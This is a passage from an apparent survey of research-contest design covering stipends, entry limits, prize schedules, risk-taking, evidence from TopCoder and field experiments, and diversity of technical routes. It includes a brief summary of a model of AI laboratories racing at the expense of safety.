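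### When teams dislike risk or lack cash

Ghosh and McAfee assume that teams are equally able, are indifferent to risk, and can pay their costs before they know whether they have won. Stipends become more attractive if any of these assumptions fails.

Consider a team that can make an attempt for 15, with a 20 percent chance of success, and faces no rivals. A prize of 100 gives it an expected profit of 5. So does a prize of 75 with a stipend of 5. A team that is indifferent to risk would accept either. Now suppose the team has reserves of 50 and values wealth by its square root, a standard way to model caution. Staying out is worth √50 = 7.07. Entering for the prize of 100 is worth

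0.8 × √35 + 0.2 × √135 = 7.06,

so the team declines. With the smaller prize and the stipend, entering is worth 7.20 and the team accepts. The sponsor's expected payment is 20 in both cases. If the sponsor is rich enough not to mind the extra certainty of paying, it has gained an entrant for nothing.

Lack of cash can exclude a team even if it is willing to take the risk. A team with reserves of 10 and no access to credit cannot make an attempt that costs 15, however large the prize. An advance of 5 lets it try. A stipend paid after the deadline would not help, and an entry fee would increase the shortfall. Duffy and colleagues could not observe this problem in their experiment, because they gave every subject enough points to cover the fee and still bid up to 120.

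Teams may also have different entry costs. A university group with a suitable laboratory might need only a few weeks' preparation, while an equally good firm would have to take staff off paying work. *Crowdsearch* (2023) models entry costs that differ between contestants and are known only to each contestant. It cites a 2016 result by Ghosh and Kleinberg that, for a fixed total prize, offering a suitable number of equal prizes maximizes participation and thereby the quality of submissions. This contrasts with Ghosh and McAfee's finding and shows that the best design depends heavily on whether a contest improves quality by attracting entrants or by making them work harder.

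### Which teams a stipend attracts

If teams differ in ability, the sponsor has to consider which teams a stipend will attract, as well as how many. Morgan, Sisak and Várdy (2015), in *The Ponds Dilemma*, model a large population of contestants who each know their own ability. If everyone would receive the same fixed sum by staying out, the chance of entering rises steadily with ability. The ablest teams are the most likely to enter without a stipend, so paying every entrant risks spending much of the money on teams that would have come anyway and attracting weaker ones.

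The pattern changes if the alternative is another contest. Suppose two contests offer the same prizes, but only one pays a show-up fee. The fee makes that contest more attractive to everyone, but as more people enter, the standard needed to win a prize rises, which matters most to contestants who are unsure of reaching it.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the fee is 10, and the chances of winning are as follows.

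| Contestant | Chance of winning without the fee | Chance of winning with the fee | Net gain from choosing the contest with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very able | 99% | 98% | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Middling | 50% | 35% | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Very weak | 1% | 0% | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Morgan and colleagues find that the contest with the higher fee for entrants attracts a disproportionate share of the most and least able contestants and repels those in the middle. The very able expect to win in either contest and the very weak expect to lose in either, so both groups choose the higher fee. Middling contestants do better where the standard is lower. In some cases, a higher fee reduces the number of entrants.

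Offering more prizes of the same size lowers the standard needed to win, which attracts contestants of middling ability. Larger prizes appeal most to the very able, who expect to win one, and have little effect on the weakest. A sponsor that competes with other contests for strong entrants should therefore prefer larger prizes to a larger fee for every entrant, unless it can turn the weakest away.

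These results come from a setting closer to a job market than to most research contests, with very many contestants and many equal prizes. In the basic model, nobody chooses how hard to work, but Morgan and colleagues show that the findings still hold when contestants do choose, as long as the two contests are not too different. With five research teams and one prize, a single strong entrant can change everyone else's chances, an effect the model leaves out.

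### Entrants who come for the fee

A sponsor who cannot observe effort also risks paying teams that do no work. In the search example with the mixture, a team that does nothing gains 10, while one that sets up and searches gains 2. The sponsor may then pay out 100 in all for a single draw, with five teams registered and only one at work. A second working team would compete away the further prize of 50, and neither would recover its set-up cost of 8.

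The obvious remedy is screening. The sponsor can ask for a proposal, inspect a team's equipment before paying, or hold back the stipend until the team has shown a working prototype. Each check has to distinguish real work from a convincing imitation, and it makes entry more expensive for honest teams, who could spend their whole stipend on passing a demanding qualifying round.

A record of past performance makes entrants easier to screen. TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests, rates every participant and admits only those above a certain rating to its upper division. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, argue that this lets the company accept anyone as a member with little harm to its best contests, because weak newcomers start in the lower division. A sponsor running its first contest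 on a new problem has no such ratings.

The sponsor could instead sell places, in the hope that the ablest teams will bid most. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, show that they do not always do so. In the auction they analyse, the sponsor admits the highest bidders and charges each of them the highest losing bid. A firm therefore has to consider what a place would be worth if it only just got in, in which case all the other entrants would be abler. Its profit depends on its costs relative to theirs. A very able firm would face even abler rivals in that case, so it may bid no more than a less able firm would. Whether the auction picks the ablest firms depends on how costs vary across the population. Teams also have to pay up front, which excludes those short of cash that a stipend might have brought in.

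### Why two teams may be enough

If set-up is expensive, the sponsor can pay for it and limit the number of teams. In the search example, the sponsor could admit two teams, give each 8 for set-up and offer the winner a further 84. The expected best result is then 0.968 by Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formulas. If the sponsor spends the same 100 on five teams, with 8 for each and 60 for the winner, it falls to 0.944. The three additional set-ups take 24 out of the prize, and each team searches less.

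Fullerton and McAfee reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms choose how much research to do. A firm's chance of having the best innovation equals its share of the total research, and the quality of that innovation depends only on the total.

Suppose the sponsor wants 50 units of research, each unit costs a firm 1, and each firm has a set-up cost of 8. With two firms, the sponsor must offer a prize of 100 to get 25 units from each. Each firm expects to win 50 and spends 33, leaving 17 that the sponsor can recover as an entry fee. The net cost is 100 − 34 = 66. With five firms, a prize of 62.5 is enough to get 10 units from each. But each firm expects to win only 12.5 and spends 18, so the sponsor has to pay each one a stipend of 5.5. The net cost is 62.5 + 27.5 = 90. The research costs 50 either way, so the extra 24 is the cost of setting up three more firms.

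For m identical firms, the net cost is always the cost of the research plus m set-up costs, so the sponsor should admit as few firms as possible. It needs at least two, because a lone firm would win with almost no research. If firms have different costs, Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two is still cheapest as long as the ratio of the weakest firm's cost to the average cost of the admitted firms does not fall as more firms are admitted.

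The argument depends on research by a new team being a perfect substitute for the same amount of research by a team already in the contest. This assumption is reasonable if all teams draw on the same methods and have plenty of time, but less so if a deadline limits how much any one team can try.

### Whether more rivals weaken effort

Another reason to limit entry, which Taylor gave in 1995, is that each contestant does less research when there are more of them. His model has a deadline, and a team can make only a limited number of draws. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that he left out part of the effect. They report that Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor (2026) found the same error independently.

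A new rival reduces a team's chance of winning, which makes another draw less attractive. Taylor counted this effect. The rival also makes it riskier to stop with a borderline result. Suppose each team can take two draws and stops after the first if it scores above 0.79. A team that stops at exactly 0.79 wins only if no rival beats that score with either draw. The chance of this is 62 percent against one rival and 15 percent against four. In the larger field, the team loses less by paying for another draw, so it may raise its standard.

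Which effect wins depends on how much profit the team stands to lose. Let V be each team's expected profit from the contest, W the prize, N the number of teams, and A the chance that a given team never reaches the common standard. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that adding competitors raises the standard when

V × ln(1/A) > (W/N²) × (1 − A^N).

The left side measures the growing danger of stopping too soon, and the right side measures the falling chance of a prize. With unlimited search, V is zero, so more rivals always reduce effort. With a deadline and cheap draws, V can be large enough that the standard rises at first as rivals are added.

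The table shows both cases for a single prize of 100, draws that cost 4 each, no set-up cost, and quality distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Standard, unlimited draws | Expected best, unlimited draws | Standard, two draws | Expected best, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.973 | 0.79 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.86 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.964 | 0.87 | 0.940 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.963 | 0.67 | 0.963 |
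| 20 | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0.25 | 0.962 |

With unlimited draws, admitting two teams gives the best result, and each additional team lowers it slightly. With two draws each, teams become more selective as their number rises to eight, and the best result keeps improving well past that number. With twenty teams, the prize is spread across so many that most accept almost any first draw.

The correction removes Taylor's general reason for restricting entry, but it doesn't show that entry should be unrestricted. In the two-draw case, going from eight teams to fifteen raises the expected best result by only 0.023. If each team also had to spend 8 on set-up, the seven added teams would together spend 56 for that gain.

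Admitting more teams helps more when very good results are rare but possible. Suppose the chance of a draw exceeding x is 1/x², a heavy-tailed case from the last section. With two draws per team, going from two teams to five raises the expected best result by 57 percent, from 3.5 to 5.5, compared with 14 percent when quality is uniform. With unlimited draws, the expected best result still falls, from 9.4 to 9.1, because two determined teams can search the tail as thoroughly as five. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that when search is limited, for any number of teams there is a tail heavy enough to make admitting more teams better, even after the sponsor has adjusted the prize.

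Admitting more players also has mixed effects in contests where luck is added to effort. Ryvkin and Drugov (2017), in *Tournaments*, find that if the distribution of luck has a single peak, each contestant's effort can rise with the number of players, but once it starts to fall it keeps falling. Total effort may rise or fall. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* finds that contestants work harder in a larger group if favourable draws are fairly likely, and less hard if they are unlikely. Laboratory and field experiments in that study gave the theory substantial support.

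### Evidence from programming contests

The best field evidence on the number of entrants comes from TopCoder's regular programming contests. Participants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scores their solutions for accuracy and speed. TopCoder divides several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20, and each entrant competes against the others in the same room. Rooms differ in size because entrants do not divide evenly into groups of 20 and some do not turn up. Researchers can therefore compare people who worked on the same problem at the same time against different numbers of rivals.

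Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured how scores changed with the number of competitors in a room. They used 9,661 combinations of room and problem from 2001 to 2007, covering 645 problems, and adjusted for differences in skill between rooms. Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, against a mean of 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 8 percent. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per additional competitor, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

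The two results fit an account credited to Terwiesch and Xu (2008), whose model combines two opposing effects. Adding rivals weakens the incentive to work, which lowers scores in general, but it also gives the sponsor more chances of an exceptional solution, which helps only the best score. At TopCoder the two effects roughly cancelled out for the typical problem.

The balance depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to one of TopCoder's 16 categories, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. The rest combined several categories. In one single-category problem, entrants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened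 it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests.

| Change per additional competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One category | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several categories | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant for both scores. When nobody knows which method will work, extra competitors discourage the others less and are more likely to find something better. This supports admitting more competitors when the problem is uncertain, though a gain of 2.2 points per competitor is small. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study doesn't show whether a sponsor should admit two teams or five.

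Boudreau and co-authors (2015) tested a prediction of Moldovanu and Sela's model using data on 2,775 people who competed in 755 rooms with cash prizes. Additional rivals should barely affect the weakest contestants, who have little chance anyway. Middling contestants should try less hard because their chances fall, and the most able should try harder because they have a lead worth defending. The estimates followed this pattern. Most participants scored lower in larger rooms, and only about 5 percent of the observations came from people skilled enough to score higher.

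Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the model to the data and simulated an increase in room size from 14 to 25. The mean score, typically about 270, fell by 41 points, while the highest score rose by 386. When the prize money grew in proportion to the room size, the mean rose by 113 and the highest score by 1,096.

The simulated gains for the best entry are uncertain, partly because no room in the data had more than 20 people, so some of the increase comes from extending the model beyond the observed range. The simulated rise of 386 points is about 35 points per additional competitor over three problems, or about 12 per problem. In the 2011 study, which measured the best scores directly, even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was only about 2 points per competitor per problem. The samples differ, since the later study used only contests with cash prizes, but such a large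 gap suggests that the simulation overstates the benefit. The evidence that most people reduce their effort as more rivals enter is much stronger.

TopCoder also has to persuade losers to enter again. It keeps the rooms small, partly to avoid intimidating people and partly to spread the prize money among one or two dozen winners out of several hundred entrants. In its early years it tried filling the rooms in order of rating, but members disliked this, so it changed to random assignment. Only about a third of the contests in the 2011 study had cash prizes. Members also compete for public ratings, which employers such as Google and Microsoft use in recruiting, so someone who finishes fifth may still gain from entering. A research team that has spent a year on a failed attempt may gain much less, and a sponsor who wants that team in a second contest may have to pay part of its costs.

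## How the payment scheme changes risk-taking

A payment scheme also affects what kind of work a team does. A team can often choose between a reliable method and one that usually fails but sometimes gives a much better result. Even if both take the same effort, one scheme may favour the reliable method and another the risky one.

### A safe method or a gamble

Suppose each of five teams can use a safe method, which always gives a result worth 5, or a gamble, which gives a result worth 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Both methods cost the same, and the gambles succeed or fail independently. The gamble is worth only 3 on average.

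Under winner-take-all, with ties settled by lot, teams may gamble anyway. If all five play safe, each has a 20 percent chance of the prize. A team that switches to the gamble raises its chance to 30 percent, because it beats the other four whenever the gamble succeeds. If the gamble fails, the team finishes last and receives nothing, the same as every other losing team.

Not everyone gambles, however. If all five did, a team that switched back to the safe method would win whenever the other four failed, which happens 24 percent of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each team gambles with a probability q that makes the two methods equally attractive:

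(1 − 0.3q)^5 − (0.7q)^5 = 1 − q.

The left side is the chance that a safe entry wins, which happens when no gamble succeeds and at least one team plays safe. The right side is the same chance added up over the five teams. Each team plays safe with probability 1 − q and, when it does, wins a fifth of the time. The solution is q = 0.81. There is then a 75 percent chance that at least one gamble succeeds, a 19 percent chance that the best result is 5, and a 6 percent chance that all five teams fail. The expected best result is 8.5, and the average result is 3.4.

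The teams might also settle into different roles, with four gambling and one playing safe. No team then gains by switching, and the expected best result rises to 8.8 because the safe team guarantees the sponsor at least a 5.

Paying teams in proportion to output removes the incentive to gamble. If the sponsor pays 4 for each unit of quality, a team expects 20 from the safe method and 12 from the gamble. All five teams choose the safe method, so the best and average results are both 5. Teams make the same choice if the sponsor divides a fixed 100 among them in proportion to quality, and fixing the total also avoids the enforcement problem that Taylor raised.

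A flat payment of 20 gives a team no reason to prefer either method, so its choice depends on other things, such as curiosity, caution or concern for its reputation.

The mixture, which pays every team 10 and the best team a further 50, leads to exactly the same gambling as winner-take-all. In the search model, where each draw cost money, this mixture halved the teams' search. Here the gamble costs no more than the safe method, so even a small extra payment for winning makes teams care only about coming first. This is true even of very cautious teams, because a team receives either 10 or 60 and wants the best chance of the 60.

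Splitting the prize has a much larger effect. With two prizes of 50, if the other four teams play safe, a team has a 40 percent chance of a prize if it also plays safe and a 30 percent chance if it gambles, so all five play safe. They also all play safe with four prizes of 25.

Whether a gamble is attractive also depends on the number of teams. If the others all play safe, a gamble that succeeds 30 percent of the time is attractive only when an equal share of the prize is less than 30 percent, which requires at least four teams.

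| Teams under winner-take-all | Chance each team gambles | Expected best result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 45% | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 81% | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 100% | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100% | 9.7 | 3.0 |

### When the sponsor should want the gamble

Gambling is better for a sponsor who will use only the best of the five results (8.5 against 5), while the safe method is better for one who will use all of them (5 against 3.4). If the sponsor needs one result worth at least 8, gambling gives it a 75 percent chance and the safe method gives it none. If a result worth 4 is enough, the safe method is certain to provide it, while winner-take-all carries a 6 percent chance of getting nothing.

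Even a sponsor who wants only the best result can get too much gambling, because teams that care only about rank ignore how good the safe method is. If the safe method gave 9.5 instead of 5, each team would still gamble with probability 0.81, because 10 would still beat 9.5. The expected best result would be 9.3, slightly less than the 9.5 the sponsor could have had for certain. The sponsor also gains much less from gambling if the gambles are not independent. If all five teams gambled on the same idea, so that they succeeded or failed together, the expected best result would be only 3.

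### More risk and less effort

Risk-taking can also reduce effort. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) studies a tournament in which contestants choose both how hard to work and how much their results will vary. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that when luck affects the results more, a difference in effort affects who wins less, so both contestants can work less without falling behind.

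Consider two teams competing for a prize of 100. Each team's result is its effort plus luck, where luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 and an effort of e costs e²/2. In equilibrium, each team chooses an effort of 7.1 and spends 25. If both switch to riskier plans that double the standard deviation to 8, effort falls to 3.5 and spending to 6. Each still wins half the time, so each is 19 better off. A team also gains by switching alone, as long as both teams see how risky the plans are before choosing their effort.

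The average result falls from 7.1 to 3.5. The expected best of the two falls less, from 9.3 to 8.0, because the difference in luck between the teams now tends to be larger. If the teams could double the spread again, the expected best would rise to 10.8, almost all of it due to luck. A sponsor who wants the best result may therefore benefit, but only if the teams can take very large risks.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. An extreme result no longer wins, so contestants take little risk and work hard. The remedy might suit a firm that wants dependable work, but it would defeat the purpose of a contest meant to produce a breakthrough.

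Experiments give this theory mixed support. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) cites a 2010 experiment by Petra Nieken in which subjects worked less when luck played a larger part, as the theory predicts, but did not choose the highest risk available. Overconfidence is one possible reason for their caution. A contestant who wrongly believes it is the stronger of the two may prefer the safer plan because luck could erase the lead it thinks it has.

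### Gambling at a loss

In the five-team example, teams could only take the gamble or leave it. *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) lets contestants decide how long to keep gambling. One motivation was casino tournaments, in which players buy chips and gamble with them, and whoever ends with the most chips wins the pooled money. In the model, each player starts with the same stake, which rises and falls at random. Players can stop at any time and are out if their stake reaches zero. They cannot see how the others are doing.

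Players gamble even when the odds are against them. If everyone else stopped immediately, a player could keep gambling until they were either slightly ahead or bankrupt. By aiming for a small enough lead, they could bring their chance of winning as close to 100% as they wanted. Everyone reasons this way, so in equilibrium all players gamble for longer and their results vary widely.

The average loss is largest when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable. Suppose five players start with 100 each, and a day's gambling changes a stake by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the results of Seel and Strack's equilibrium formula for gambles with different average daily changes.

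| Average change per day | Average final stake | Expected best final stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 278 |
| −0.25 | 78 | 194 |
| −1.25 | 66 | 131 |
| −10 | 88 | 104 |

Players stop early and lose little when their stake shrinks by an average of 10 a day, but when it shrinks by only 1.25 a day, they continue for much longer and lose a third of it in total. Seel and Strack apply the model to fund managers competing for a bonus or promotion, whose investors may lose most when the available investments are only slightly bad.

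The best final stake exceeds 100 in every row, even though gambling lowers the average in three of the four. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, prove that winner-take-all maximizes the expected best result in this model, whether the gamble gains or loses on average. For a sponsor who cares about the average, winner-take-all is also best if the gamble is favourable, but equal prizes for everyone except the last-placed entrant are best if it is unfavourable.

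Their finding about the best entry depends on players being free to stop at any point. A player with a good result can keep it, whereas the teams whose safe method was worth 9.5 had to give that up to try for 10. Research projects can be of either kind. A team that improves a working prototype step by step can stop when it is satisfied, but a team that builds one unproven design may have nothing else to submit.

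In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested the theory in a laboratory stopping task. They gave different subjects gambles with different average losses, and varied each subject's payment scheme. Subjects took risks in every treatment, but they did not always behave as the theory predicts, partly because they enjoyed gambling when money was at stake.

### How prizes shape the spread of results

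*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models how much risk contestants take under a given prize schedule. Every contestant has the same average performance and can choose any distribution of outcomes with that average, as long as no outcome falls below zero.

If each of five teams has an average performance of 100, the equilibrium results are as follows.

| Prize schedule | Range of results | Median result | Expected best result |
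|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 to 500 | 31 | 278 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 to 500 | 31 | 278 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 0 to 200 | 100 | 167 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 0 to 125 | 117 | 124 |

Under winner-take-all, a team's results are usually poor and occasionally excellent (positive skew). With four equal prizes, a team needs only to avoid last place, so its results are usually a little above average and occasionally very bad (negative skew). Fang and colleagues prove that, for a given number of contestants, winner-take-all gives the widest spread of results and the most positive skew, while equal prizes for all but the last give the narrowest spread and the most negative skew.

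The first two rows are identical because the choice of risk depends only on how much each prize exceeds the last-place prize. Paying the worst performer can therefore encourage risk even when the money comes out of the first prize. Suppose the schedule in the safe-or-gamble example is 65, 15, 10, 10, 0. A team whose rivals all play safe expects 0.3 × 65 = 19.5 from the gamble and 20 from the safe method, so it plays safe. If the sponsor takes 5 from the first prize and 5 from the second and adds both to the last, the schedule becomes 60, 10, 10, 10, 10. The gamble is then worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and the team takes it, because a team that fails now receives as much as one that finishes second.

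Adding contestants to a winner-take-all contest also increases the spread and skew of each team's results. With two teams, each team's median result is 100 and the expected best is 133. With ten, the median is 2 and the expected best is 526, although each team still averages 100. These figures exaggerate what a sponsor could hope for, because the model lets teams accept a slightly higher chance of failure in return for a chance at any result, however extreme, and few research teams have such a wide choice.

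Older models, which restrict contestants to symmetric risks, tend to predict that contestants take as much risk as possible if fewer than half of them win prizes, and no risk if more than half do. In Fang and colleagues' model, risk instead rises gradually as the real gains from the prizes become more unequal.

In their laboratory test, subjects used a graphical tool to build the distribution from which the computer would draw their performance, so the researchers could see the chosen risks directly instead of inferring them from a few draws. As predicted, subjects chose positive skew when the top prizes were much larger than the rest and negative skew when most contestants won. Adding rivals without adding winners increased spread and skew. When the researchers increased the numbers of contestants and winners together, the predicted increase in spread did not occur, although results did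 cluster more around a few levels.

A sponsor who already pays everything to the winner can encourage still more risk with a submission fee. *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (Whitmeyer, 2021) adds such a fee to Seel and Strack's model, and contestants pay it only after seeing their own results. The fee discourages teams from submitting poor results, so they have less reason to avoid total failure. An entry fee instead reduces the number of teams that start. With five teams, a prize of 100 and a gamble that breaks even on average, a submission fee of 5 raises the expected best result from 278 to 300, and each team ends with nothing to submit 47 percent of the time.

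### When teams can see how they are doing

Teams may take different risks once they know the standings. Suppose a team in the safe-or-gamble example learns that a rival has already achieved a 6. The safe method is now certain to lose, so the team will take even a gamble with a 1 percent chance of success if it has nothing better.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) analyses risk-taking in a contest between two contestants who observe each other's progress. Each can advance at a steady rate or take a risky course, and only the leader can win at any given moment. The follower takes the risky course, however poor its average return, until it falls far enough behind to give up. The leader usually advances steadily when the risky course is worse on average. If the risky course is moderately better, a leader with a large lead may also take it to try to drive the follower out. When the sponsor can divide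 a fixed budget between the winner and the loser, winner-take-all is best only if the budget is small.

Information about rivals also mattered in the experiment by Brookins and colleagues. Subjects predicted whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn over some of the cards first, which made a prediction safer but left fewer resources for later ones. Without information about other subjects, competitive pay could lead them to gather more evidence than noncompetitive pay did. When subjects learned others' strategies or scores, those under competitive pay gathered less evidence than those under noncompetitive pay. Competitors reduced their own evidence gathering only when they saw both the strategies and the scores of their peers, which let them see how risk and success went together.

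A sponsor may encourage teams to take more risk by publishing a leaderboard, without changing the prizes. But the added risk might come from hurried forecasts rather than ambitious research.

### One prize or ten in a field experiment

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) compared offering one prize with offering ten in a software contest in Baja California, Mexico, run with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life sciences company. The contest was open to students, the company's non-management staff and people at other technology firms. Entrants had 54 hours to design and build software that would help small clinics and laboratories use expensive medical equipment.

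Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and 91 formed 39 teams of two or three. They chose whether to work alone before they knew how the prizes would be divided. The researchers then randomly assigned half of the 132 entrants to each scheme, balancing the numbers of teams and individuals. One group competed for a single prize of $15,000. In the other, the top four entries received $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six received $600 each. Three of six expert judges assessed each submission without knowing which scheme applied to it.

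About a third of the entrants in each group submitted something, giving 42 entries in all.

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, all entries | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| Novelty, all entries | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Novelty, teams | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| Novelty, individuals | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.41 |

Entries competing for the single prize scored 23 percent higher for novelty, which the judges assessed by comparing each entry with products already on the market. Neither overall quality nor any of the other four criteria differed significantly. The gain in novelty was 24 percent among teams and 16 percent among individuals, but the gain among individuals was too small to distinguish from chance with only 19 entries.

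In the first version of their paper, from February 2020, Graff Zivin and Lyons concluded that the response to the payment scheme came from teams. In their June revision, they acknowledge that they cannot rule out the same effect on the novelty of individuals' work. The evidence that teams and individuals respond differently is somewhat stronger for the number of submissions. About 70 percent of teams submitted an entry under the single prize, compared with 47 percent under ten prizes, while individuals showed no such increase.

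They also changed their view of risk aversion, which they had measured in a survey before the contest. The February version reported that only the less cautious half of the entrants produced significantly more novel work for the single prize. In the revision, the gain is 25 percent for the less cautious half and 22 percent for the more cautious half. Only the first is statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to suggest that risk aversion altered the response. This is consistent with the argument that even a cautious team facing a single prize should maximize its chance of winning. The sample is too small to be conclusive, at roughly half the size the researchers had planned.

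The experiment supports the view that a single prize leads people to try more unusual ideas, but it gives less support to the prediction that results will vary more. The standard errors in the February paper imply that scores varied somewhat less under the single prize, with standard deviations of 0.8 for novelty and 0.7 for overall quality, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 under ten prizes. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a five-point scale leaves little room for an exceptional entry to stand out. But a sponsor cannot infer from the higher average novelty that the best entry was better.

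Most participants in both groups, including the person who won the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes. If the sponsor had announced the schemes before registration, the single prize might have attracted fewer people.

### Paying for the final result and tolerating early failure

A contest rewards results at the end, but many teams are also judged along the way. Suppose a team works for two periods and can try the gamble in the first. In the second, it can use the new method again if the gamble succeeded or return to the safe method if it failed. A team that plays safe in both periods produces 5 + 5 = 10. A team that tries the gamble expects 3 in the first period and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 in the second, or 9.5 in total. The team will therefore play safe if the sponsor pays for output in both periods, but will try the gamble if the sponsor pays only for the second, since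 6.5 is more than 5.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this idea at Harvard Business School. Each subject ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and lemon and sugar content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to move to the school and sell sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. A subject who moved had to change several other things before profits improved, so early experiments usually lost money.

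The researchers compared three payment schemes.

| Payment scheme | Subjects | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 80% |

Subjects paid for all their profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first ten periods, they tried a location other than the business district half the time, while subjects paid only for later profits did so 80 percent of the time. Among subjects paid for all their profits, the more cautious ones were less likely to find the best strategy.

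Participants on a fixed wage explored a good deal, but less systematically than those paid for their later profits. Only 55 percent of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of the other group. They could fail without losing pay, but they earned nothing extra for learning from their failures.

Ederer and Manso then gave two more groups the scheme that paid for later profits, but warned them that the experiment would end after ten periods if their early profits were too low. The share who found the best location fell to 45 percent in the group given only this warning, but recovered to 65 percent in the group also promised a compensation payment if stopped early. Similarly, in the two-period example, if the sponsor dismisses a team whose first attempt fails, experimenting is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the team, so it plays safe. A severance payment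 worth more than 2.9 units of quality would make it experiment again.

The subjects worked alone and did not compete for a prize, so the experiment does not show how tolerance of failure would affect a contest. But it suggests that a stipend will encourage more exploration if teams keep it after an early setback and a later reward gives them a reason to use what they learned. A sponsor who eliminates the weakest teams halfway through may lose those with the most ambitious plans.

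### When outsiders bear the losses

So far, the only consequence of a failed gamble has been a poor result for the sponsor. If it also harms other people, neither the prize schedule nor the best entry's quality reflects the damage. In the safe-or-gamble example, winner-take-all raises the expected best result by 3.5 and leads to 2.8 failed gambles on average. If each failure does outsiders more than 1.2 units of harm, the total harm exceeds the gain, but the teams have no reason to take less risk.

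*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a related argument to three AI laboratories competing for one commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster progress improves a laboratory's chance of winning but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, and each considers only the third of the danger added by its speed that falls on itself.

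In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6 percent. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the others slow down much less, and the probability falls only to 57 percent.

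Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose that pace. The model therefore shows how much difference a common rule might make under those assumptions, but it does not test them. If the initial probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 4 percent. Even the common rule maximizes only the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out losses to the rest of the world.

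## Whether teams try different routes

Ten teams that each have a 0.2 probability of success give the sponsor an 89 percent chance of at least one success, but only if their outcomes are independent. Teams that take the same route, or technical approach, will all fail if that route cannot work.

Suppose a route is workable with probability r, and each team on a workable route succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. Then n teams on that route give the sponsor a chance of

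r × [1 − (1 − s)^n],

which never exceeds r. Extra teams protect the sponsor against poor execution but not against a bad route. In every row below, one team alone has a 20 percent chance.

| Chance the route works (r) | Chance a team then succeeds (s) | 1 team | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 32% | 46% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

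In the bottom row, ten teams do little better than one. Two teams on two separate routes of that kind would give the sponsor a 36 percent chance of success, as long as the routes succeed or fail independently. Letina and Schmutzler note that the longitude prize of 1714 had two competing approaches. One used the position of the moon. The other, which eventually succeeded, used a clock that kept accurate Greenwich time at sea, and adding more astronomers to the lunar method would not have produced it.

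### Two teams and two routes

Suppose two teams can each choose route A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or route B, which succeeds with probability 0.4. The routes are independent, and teams on the same route succeed or fail together.

If the sponsor pays 50 to every team that succeeds, a team expects 25 from A and 20 from B, whatever the other team does. Both choose A, and the sponsor has a 50 percent chance of at least one success.

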